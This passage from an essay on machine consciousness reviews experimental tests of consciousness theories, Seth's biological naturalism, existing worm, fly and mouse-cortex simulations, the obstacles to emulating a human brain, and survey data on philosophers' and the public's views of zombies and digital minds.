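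| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognize faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 showed activity that tracked how long the image lasted. Workspace theory predicts a prefrontal response when the image appears and another when it vanishes, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both at the predicted times. Weak equipment can't easily explain this, because many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, and some electrodes elsewhere showed both responses. This was the theory's most serious failure, since people see the image vanish and their workspace ought to register the change.

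IIT's most serious failure was that the synchronization it predicted was not found. This failure is easier to excuse, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction. IIT passed the agreed test about duration, but the information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even though people kept seeing the face. A different measure of connectivity that the team explored later fitted workspace theory better than IIT.

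Neither theory did well enough to settle what an emulation would experience, and probably no result could have. Ferrante and colleagues explain that they tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness because its mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly. If the predicted location turns out to be wrong, a supporter can revise it without giving up the core. Even if IIT had passed every test in this experiment, its claims about computers would have gained little support, because several other theories, including some that a functionalist could accept, also locate visual experience at the back of the brain.

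*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the results reveal more about the limits of current measurements than about the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons. Better measurements may well show which theory is right about brains, but researchers would still have to argue that its core claims apply to silicon.

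### The case for living matter

Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers matter for consciousness. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, tries to be more specific in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

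Seth argues, in part, that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and running it leaves the circuits unchanged. But when a neuron fires, it alters its own chemistry and sometimes its connections, which affects how it fires later. Seth therefore doubts that anyone could separate the mind's program from the brain, or that such a program exists.

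A functionalist can accept all of this and conclude that the emulation must include the chemistry. It can update the numbers for a simulated neuron each time the neuron fires, to match the changes in a real one. This reply answers the claim that a brain is too intricate to copy, but it is weaker if some of the functions that matter are themselves metabolic. In his essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth mentions evidence that neurons fire partly to clear away waste products, and says that a perfect silicon replacement would therefore need a silicon metabolism. An emulation can lower the number that represents waste in a simulated cell without removing any physical waste.

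An emulation would simulate the clearing of waste without the real chemical turnover. If clearing waste contributes to experience through its effects on how neurons fire, the simulated version has the corresponding effects, but if the chemical turnover matters in itself, the emulation lacks it. The evidence about waste supports, at most, the claim that clearance matters through its effects on firing.

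Seth tries to supply the missing reason with an argument from self-maintenance. A living thing has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and much else within narrow limits or die. Seth argues that the brain does this by constantly predicting the state of the body, and that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive are what those predictions feel like. This regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts. Pain fits the account well because it is closely connected with keeping the body intact.

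The functionalist can reply that the emulation also has a body to regulate. If its simulated blood sugar falls too low, its simulated neurons will fail. Seth would say that nothing is really at stake, because the chip is equally safe whether the simulated woman lives or dies. That is true, but the emulation can keep running as an organized system only if variables such as blood sugar stay within range. One could also put the program in a robot that had to find its own electricity and repair itself. Seth might still object that the robot's parts don't rebuild themselves as cells do. He would then need to explain why self-maintenance has to reach the level of molecules before a system can feel pain, and his theory of emotion, which is mainly about prediction and control, doesn't obviously explain this.

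Unconscious people don't help to settle the matter either. A person under deep anaesthesia still metabolizes and rebuilds cells, so these processes aren't enough for consciousness, but Seth claims only that they are necessary. Testing that claim would require a system with the right organization but no metabolism, such as a brain emulation.

He also argues that a computation is the same however long its steps take, whereas brains change continuously and their timing is part of how they work. A functionalist can reply that a simulation may use steps so short that the error is smaller than the brain's own noise. This answers the objection about accuracy, but not the idea that experience flows and so requires something that physically flows. That idea assumes that an experience must share the properties of the process that produces it. We don't usually assume this, since nothing in the brain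 has to turn red when we see a tomato. A functionalist who is still worried could ask for analog hardware that runs at the brain's speed, without requiring living cells.

Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, treat dependence on a substrate as a restriction on what can carry out a given function, rather than as a separate level in their scheme. A biological naturalist and a functionalist could then agree that function is what matters but disagree about whether a computer can perform it. For an emulation, they would still disagree about whether regulating numbers that represent a body is the same kind of activity as regulating a body.

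### What researchers have built so far

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, has the smallest nervous system that people have tried to simulate in full. Scientists first published its wiring in 1986. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, connected a detailed model of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards an attractant as real worms do. Nobody has reproduced everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, so they still have to estimate the strength of many connections.

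In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, taken from electron microscope images of an adult fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron has a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, which rises or falls when connected neurons fire, and it fires when its voltage reaches −45. The strength of an input depends on the number of synapses, and whether it raises or lowers the voltage depends on which transmitter the sending neuron probably uses. The model's only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse.

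This simple model did surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired. To check that the wiring was responsible, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, and the neuron then fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They also used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthparts when activated. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of those produced the movement when the researchers activated them with light in living flies. Of the other 95, 4 also produced it. The model also identified the main neurons of the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Across 164 predictions it was right 91% of the time, or 84% without the test of the 106 cell types, most of which didn't produce the movement.

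The model's mistakes help show how much detail a brain simulation needs. It misjudged neurons that work by inhibiting others, because its neurons are silent until something activates them, which leaves these cells nothing to inhibit. It also misjudged a cell type called Usnea, which the researchers suspected uses neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model lacks. When they blocked a gene in those cells that is needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. This chemistry mattered to the flies' behavior, so the obvious remedy is to add neuropeptides to the model.

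In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention when it connected this brain model to a virtual body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In Eon's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of published parts, including Shiu's brain model, a model of the visual system and a body with 87 joints. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from its brain. The simulation uses a handful of these to make the body turn, go forward, clean itself or feed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the leg movements. The team set the links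 between brain and body by hand. Eon Systems calls the visual system "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. The model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and Eon Systems says it doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. After they trained this "digital sphinx" with deep reinforcement learning, it walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. Shiu's earlier test with shuffled connections is better evidence, because it showed the result depended on the real wiring. Shiu, who now works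 at Eon, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

A more complete map may allow a better model. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to our spinal cord. The neurobiologist Rachel Wilson says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* that earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat". Someone still has to turn the new map into a working simulation.

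The largest detailed simulation is of a mouse's cortex. Researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku in November 2025. It has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), it covers 86 connected regions. GeekWire reports that each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments and that the machine took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model has no plasticity, so it can't learn, and it lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. It also has no body and produces no behaviour. Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as showing the cortex in a resting state.

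The team built the simulation from databases of cell types and connections rather than copying a particular mouse, and nobody has yet mapped all the synapses of a mouse's cortex. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the work shows such simulations are technically feasible, but that making them biologically realistic would take far more experimental data.

| Model | Neurons simulated | What it reproduced | Main omissions |
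|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 2024 | 136 of 302 | Zigzag movement towards an attractant | More than half of the neurons, most behaviours |
| Fruit-fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | Activity in the circuits for feeding and cleaning the antennae | Body, spontaneous firing, neuropeptides, shapes of neurons |
| Virtual fly, 2026 | About 140,000 | Walking to food, cleaning, feeding | Most output neurons, learning, internal states; leg movements come from separate controllers |
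| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | Resting activity | Rest of the brain, body, learning, neuromodulators |

None of these models is a good test of whether emulations are conscious. Someone who thinks flies feel nothing won't expect a simulated fly to feel anything, and someone who thinks flies do have feelings can attribute a simulated fly's lack of them to the details the model leaves out.

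### The distance to a human brain

The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, roughly two thousand times as many as the simulated mouse cortex. Computing power may not be the main obstacle to simulating it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, using very simple neurons. At that scale, memory and the speed of communication between processors limit the simulations more than the number of calculations does. But a simulation with the right number of neurons doesn't emulate anyone's brain if the connections between them are wrong.

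The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of them. Storing images of an entire human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish.

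A wiring map also lacks much of what an emulation needs, because electron microscope images show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Researchers would have to infer neurons' behavior from their structure or measure it in a living brain. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that this will be possible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They recommend first working out how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, then applying the results to larger brains.

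### If a human emulation worked perfectly

Suppose researchers overcome all these obstacles and the emulation behaves as the woman would, down to the firing of single neurons. This would be strong evidence against Penrose's view, because a program would have reproduced what he thinks no program can. The technicians could also learn how much biological detail the brain's behaviour depends on by removing the simulated glia, electric fields or neuropeptides one at a time and seeing what changed, which nobody could do to a living person.

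If removing the electric fields stopped the emulation from reporting pain, researchers would learn that its reports depended on the fields, but not whether it had felt any pain before.

The technicians could also give the emulation the tests that scientists use on people. Its response to a simulated magnetic pulse would be as complex as hers, and simulated propofol would make that response simpler. In a repeat of the Cogitate experiment, its simulated cortex would show the same activity as hers. But scientists trust these tests because the results match what people with living brains report. Using them to conclude that the emulation is conscious assumes that the same activity also indicates consciousness in a computer, and Seth and the supporters of IIT have no reason to accept that assumption.

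## What philosophers, scientists and the public believe

The zombie argument relies on the judgement that zombies are conceivable, and the argument about the nation of China relies on the feeling that a billion people with radios couldn't together be in pain. If few people share such a judgement, anyone who uses it as a premise has to argue for it. Surveys can measure how widely it is shared, but not whether it is true, since most people can be wrong about what is coherent. Surveys are still useful because philosophers in a 2009 survey were quite bad at guessing their colleagues' views.

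### Philosophers on zombies

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers for their views on 100 topics. Chalmers himself defends the zombie argument. They invited 7,685 people, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists three possible answers on zombies: "inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible". About 1,600 people answered this question, and the figures include both those who accepted an answer and those who leaned towards it.

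| Answer | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Conceivable but not possible | 36.5% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |
| Other | 22.5% | 25.1% | 30.1% |

Only the last two columns show change over time. They cover about 100 mostly high-ranking departments and, unlike the first column, include people who skipped the question or didn't know the topic, counting them as "other". Opinion changed little in eleven years. "Other" grew the most, perhaps because the 2020 form made it easier to choose several answers, and those responses also count as "other" in this comparison. Among people who took both surveys, the share who thought zombies are possible rose from 20.2% to 21.7%.

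About 61% of those who answered in 2020 accept the zombie argument's first premise, that zombies are conceivable, but about 60% of that group reject the step from conceivable to possible. Dennett and Kirk's view, that zombies are inconceivable, is the least popular of the three positions. The results fit the broader split over the mind, where 51.9% favour physicalism and 32.1% reject it.

These answers concern metaphysical possibility, so they don't reveal what the respondents expect of an emulation in our world.

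### Theories of consciousness and future machines

Other questions come closer to the subject, though none asks whether a brain emulation would have experiences. On consciousness, 33.0% of about 1,000 respondents favoured functionalism, 22.0% dualism, 13.3% identity theory (on which experiences are brain states), 7.5% panpsychism and 4.5% eliminativism, which denies that there is any such thing as consciousness. Another 22.7% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one option.)

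Bourget and Chalmers assigned this question to a random sixth of the respondents and made it optional for the rest. The volunteers did little to skew the result. Functionalism was favoured by 29% of everyone who saw the question, including those who skipped it, compared with 31% of those assigned it.

Some functionalists would deny that the emulation feels pain, and some dualists would accept that it does, so the 33% doesn't measure how many philosophers would expect it to feel pain.

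The survey also asked which groups have some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39.2% said yes and 26.8% said no. Flies received slightly less support, with 34.5% saying yes and 38.4% saying no. Only 3.4% thought that some AI systems of the time, autumn 2020, were conscious. "Future AI systems" is a broad category, and respondents who said yes may have had an emulation in mind, or a robot, or nothing in particular.

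Searle's Chinese Room argument had more support than the zombie argument, since 67.1% of respondents said the room doesn't understand and 17.8% said it does. But the question was about understanding, not experience, and about one particular set-up.

### Why uploading is a different question

Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation. Of roughly 1,000 who responded, 27.5% chose "survival", 54.2% chose "death" and 18.4% gave another answer. These figures don't show how many think an emulation would have an inner life, because the question was about whether the original person would survive.

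Whether the emulation is conscious is a separate question from whether it is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned. Suppose the scan destroys her brain, and the emulation then wakes up and feels a pinch as vividly as she did. Someone could accept this and still believe that she is dead and that a new person feels the pinch.

The survey offers some evidence that respondents were thinking about the second. Another question described a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter. The rebuilt traveller is flesh and blood, and presumably few philosophers doubt that this person has experiences, yet 40.1% called the trip death and only 35.2% called it survival. Answers about uploading and teletransportation had a correlation of 0.65, one of the highest in the survey. More respondents chose "death" for uploading than for teletransportation, and doubts about digital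 consciousness may explain part of the difference.

People who say they would survive uploading presumably expect to keep having experiences. If so, 27.5% is roughly a minimum for the share who think an emulation could be conscious, and the actual share may be higher.

### Forecasts about digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people directly about brain simulations in February and March 2025: 18 who research digital minds, 18 who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 with no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, so the term covers emulations as well as AI systems.

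The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents also answered a later question about particular kinds of system and which kind would produce the first digital mind.

| Kind of system | Could in principle have experiences (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
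| Machine learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |

(The median for "no digital mind will ever exist" was 20%. Medians needn't add up to 100%.)

Brain simulations came first in principle but a distant second in practice, mainly because respondents expect them to take a long time. Some pointed to large projects that had not produced the promised results.

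Respondents who thought digital minds possible often said that what matters about the brain is how it functions, and that a computer could function the same way. Their reasons included brain emulation and the gradual replacement argument. Others doubted computational functionalism or suspected that experience needs a biological substrate. At least one thought brain-inspired hardware was a better candidate for consciousness than an ordinary simulation because it requires fewer assumptions. Another complained that the question didn't specify the kind of possibility. That complaint seems right to me, since someone who thinks digital minds are metaphysically possible but naturally impossible could honestly answer either 100% or 0%.

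The 90% figure describes this group better than it describes experts in general. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organizations and professional contacts, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. People who think conscious computers are impossible have little reason to make a career of studying them. The philosophy of religion may have a similar bias. In the PhilPapers survey, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and one likely explanation is that believers are more inclined to study religion.

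The groups also disagreed about timing. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among digital minds researchers and 15% among forecasters, of whom there were only seven. A different mix of respondents would have changed the overall estimate.

The 90% figure is how confident a typical respondent was, so it can't be compared with the share of philosophers (39.2%) who accepted that some future AI systems are conscious. If every philosopher were 60% confident, all of them might say yes.

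Caviola and Saad also report a larger and more representative 2025 survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, of AI researchers and members of the American public. The median respondent in both groups gave 2050 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that someone will have created an AI system with subjective experience. The question was about AI systems, so we can't tell from it what either group thinks of emulations. Neither the PhilPapers survey nor Caviola and Saad's gives separate results for neuroscientists, who might be more inclined to think that biology matters.

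### Whether the word "zombie" affects the answer

Most people know zombies from horror films, where they have rotting bodies, eat people and seem to lack conscious experience. Philosophers use the word for a physical copy of a human being that lacks experience but has none of the other features. Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma suspected that readers can't fully set the film version aside, and that the word itself makes it easier to accept that such a copy would lack experience.

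In a preliminary study for *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma asked people directly whether zombies are conceivable. About a quarter of participants either called the same scenario both conceivable and contradictory or said it was neither. So in the main experiment, they instead adapted Chalmers's test for positive conceivability, which is to imagine a situation and see whether the claim would be true in it.

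The participants were English speakers raised in North America with little or no training in philosophy, who had clicked on an advertisement for a free personality test. They read about future scientists who scan a person and build a molecule-for-molecule copy. The copy has the same brain and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read a version that called the copy a "zombie", and half read one that called it a "duplicate". They rated statements about the copy on a scale from 1 to 7. Of 638 eligible people, 247 passed the checks for attention and comprehension.

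The table covers the 188 participants who agreed that the copy had the original's body and behaviour. Only those who also denied that it was conscious counted as conceiving of a zombie.

| Statement that participants rejected | "Zombie" version | "Duplicate" version |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
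| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, and many participants seem not to have understood that statement. On the other three statements, participants were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to deny consciousness when they read "zombie". Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies among laypeople, and that most laypeople can't conceive of zombies at all.

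The word "zombie" does seem to affect people's judgements, but it is less clear that this damages the zombie argument. Commenting on the experiment, Keith Frankish (2022) argues that if the label influences people's judgements this strongly, those judgements are weaker evidence that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers is sceptical. In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)* (2022), he points out that philosophers made the same argument for years with labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and that those versions didn't seem notably less effective.

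Chalmers could also drop the zombie, since his argument needs only two physically identical people who see slightly different shades. But the PhilPapers question uses the word "zombies". Fischer and Sytsma think philosophers are susceptible to the same bias, and cite an unpublished study by Fischer and two other colleagues in which philosophers made similar mistakes with other words. One could test this by asking one group of philosophers the PhilPapers question as written and another group the same question with "zombies" replaced by "physical duplicates that lack experience".

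The second conclusion, that most laypeople can't conceive of zombies, is harder to accept. The story is set in our future, and participants had to say what the copy would be like. Chalmers believes that in our world a physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious too, so he would give the majority's answer if asked to predict what would happen when scientists really built one. Some participants may have been making a similar prediction.

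The story was supposed to prevent this by stating that the copy has no experience, but it does so only with the phrase "all is dark inside". Fischer and Sytsma found in another study that people can take these words to mean that someone is full of bad thoughts and feelings. They chose a metaphor because participants might have repeated a literal statement without thinking about the rest of the story. They also cite a 2014 study by Peressini, who asked undergraduates in literal terms whether there could be someone physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience. Only 12% thought so. But that question was about what is possible, and students who had never learned to distinguish between kinds of possibility may well have been thinking of what could happen in our world.

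Fischer and Sytsma argue that the minority who did conceive of zombies should defer to the majority. They grant that a bright minority can be right when most people are wrong. But education, including training in science or psychology, made no measurable difference to the answers, so they see no sign that the minority was better placed to judge. (More religious participants were slightly more likely to deny that the copy was conscious.) However, they had excluded anyone with more than minimal training in philosophy, which is the training most likely to help someone distinguish what is coherent from what would actually happen.

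### Whether people find consciousness mysterious

Chalmers has suggested that many people feel that physical processes can't explain experience. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* asks whether they do, and notes that Chalmers admits there is surprisingly little research on this.

Fischer and Sytsma report results from two studies of people recruited online. In a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, only 7% of participants disagreed that science could one day fully explain having headaches. Díaz used more specific statements, such as that the feeling of pain just is activity in a certain part of the brain, and 20 to 25% disagreed. So most people in these studies didn't start out believing that experience is beyond physical explanation.

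Philosophers seem to differ from other people. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.4% of those who answered said there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 29.8% said there isn't. The questions aren't the same, since someone can think the problem is hard and still expect science to solve it. If the difference is real, the arguments may have persuaded philosophers of something other people haven't noticed, or people who already found consciousness puzzling may have been more likely to take up philosophy.
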